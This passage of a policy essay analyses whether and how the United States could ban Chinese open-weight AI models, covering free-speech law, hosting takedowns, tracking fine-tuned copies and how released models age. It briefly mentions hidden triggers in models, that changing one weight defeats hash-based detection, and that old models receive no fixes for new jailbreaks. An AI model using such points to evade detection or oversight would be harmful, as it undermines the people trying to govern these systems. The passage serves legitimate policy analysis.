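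The government would have two replies. First, a programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much by reading 2.8 trillion weights, so a court might protect weights less or not at all. Second, in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. That decision rested mainly on the app's collection of data about 170 million American users. But a model that runs on an American company's own computers need not send any data to China, so the government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden triggers or flawed code.

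A court that treated the weights as speech would probably ask whether a narrower law could deal with those dangers. Congress could, for example, forbid Chinese models in power stations and water systems but let researchers study them. Unless it made an exception, a general ban would also stop American security experts from examining the models the government considers dangerous. The First Amendment gives Congress good reason to try purchasing rules or limits on particular uses first, though it doesn't rule out a ban.

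### Where a released file goes

Suppose Moonshot releases a successor to K3, and a month later the United States decides the model is too dangerous. The first copies are on Hugging Face, an American company, and on a Chinese download site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The US government can order Hugging Face to remove its copy and order Amazon and Microsoft to stop offering the model, whose customers there would lose access within hours. These orders would greatly reduce American use, since most users of very large models rely on a hosting company to run them.

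A bank that has already put the file on its own servers could keep running it. An order could forbid this, and the bank would probably obey because regulators inspect it, but officials could not delete the file remotely or find every other private copy. At 100 megabits a second, K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes about 35 hours to download, while a 4-gigabyte Qwen model takes a little over five minutes. People could share either file directly with one another, as they did with the first Llama and with PGP, but far fewer could run K3.

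Changed copies of a model are harder to find than exact ones. A website can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, but changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. Investigators could still compare the weights themselves, because a fine-tuned model usually remains close to the original, but they need the suspected file to do so. If the model is available only through an API, they have to judge from its answers.

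Lawmakers would also have to decide when a derivative no longer counts as Chinese. A ban on every derivative would affect the models that Thomson Reuters built from Qwen weights. If the ban covered only the original files, a company could avoid it with a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning. A small LoRA correction is also hard to classify, because somebody can publish it as a separate file that contains none of the original weights.

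| Measure | What it can reach | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a Chinese export licence | Future versions | Weights already published |
| Government purchasing ban | Agencies and their contractors | Other users |
| Entity List | The developer's supply of American chips and tools | Downloads and hosting |
| Sanctions or liability for hosts | Large cloud providers | Private copies, many foreign hosts |
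| Download ban | Official download sites, companies that regulators inspect | Hidden copies, users abroad |

The American ban on software from the Russian company Kaspersky shows how a ban works when the software is already on users' computers. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales of Kaspersky's antivirus program from 20 July and updates from 29 September, but let existing users keep the program. Without updates, an antivirus program cannot recognise new viruses and soon becomes useless. Downloaded model weights do not receive automatic updates, so their users would notice a similar ban much less.

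### How quickly an unsupported model loses value

A downloaded model falls behind newer ones faster on some tasks than on others. In Thomson Reuters' tests, Kimi K3 did only slightly better on average than Qwen3.5, which came out five months earlier, but much better on coding. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and developer.

Old models last longest in jobs where meeting a fixed standard is enough. If a tax office needs software that sends 95% of letters to the right department, and its current model gets 97% right, a new model that gets 99% right is useful but not essential. A company that sells a coding assistant has to keep up with its competitors, so it may need to replace its model several times a year.

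Researchers also keep using old models. Llama still accounted for a noticeable share of the papers in Dunivin's study a year after Llama 4's release, though some of those papers describe experiments from months earlier. Scientists who want others to be able to repeat their experiments have good reason to use a model file that never changes.

Some ageing is easy to repair. A model trained in 2026 has no data on the tax rates for 2028, but its owner can supply them with each question. The owner may also have to keep an old version of the software that runs the model, or adapt the model to new chips. New jailbreaks are harder to deal with, because nobody will send the owner a fix. The owner has to add filters or train the model further, and a small organisation may not have the staff to do either.

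As a released model ages, some of its dangers also shrink more than others. If the model can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies can use it to find and repair that flaw, which makes the model less useful to attackers except against old routers and hospital machines that nobody updates. Instructions for making a poison remain just as dangerous when a better model appears, so the case for checking a model before its release is strongest for dangers of that kind.
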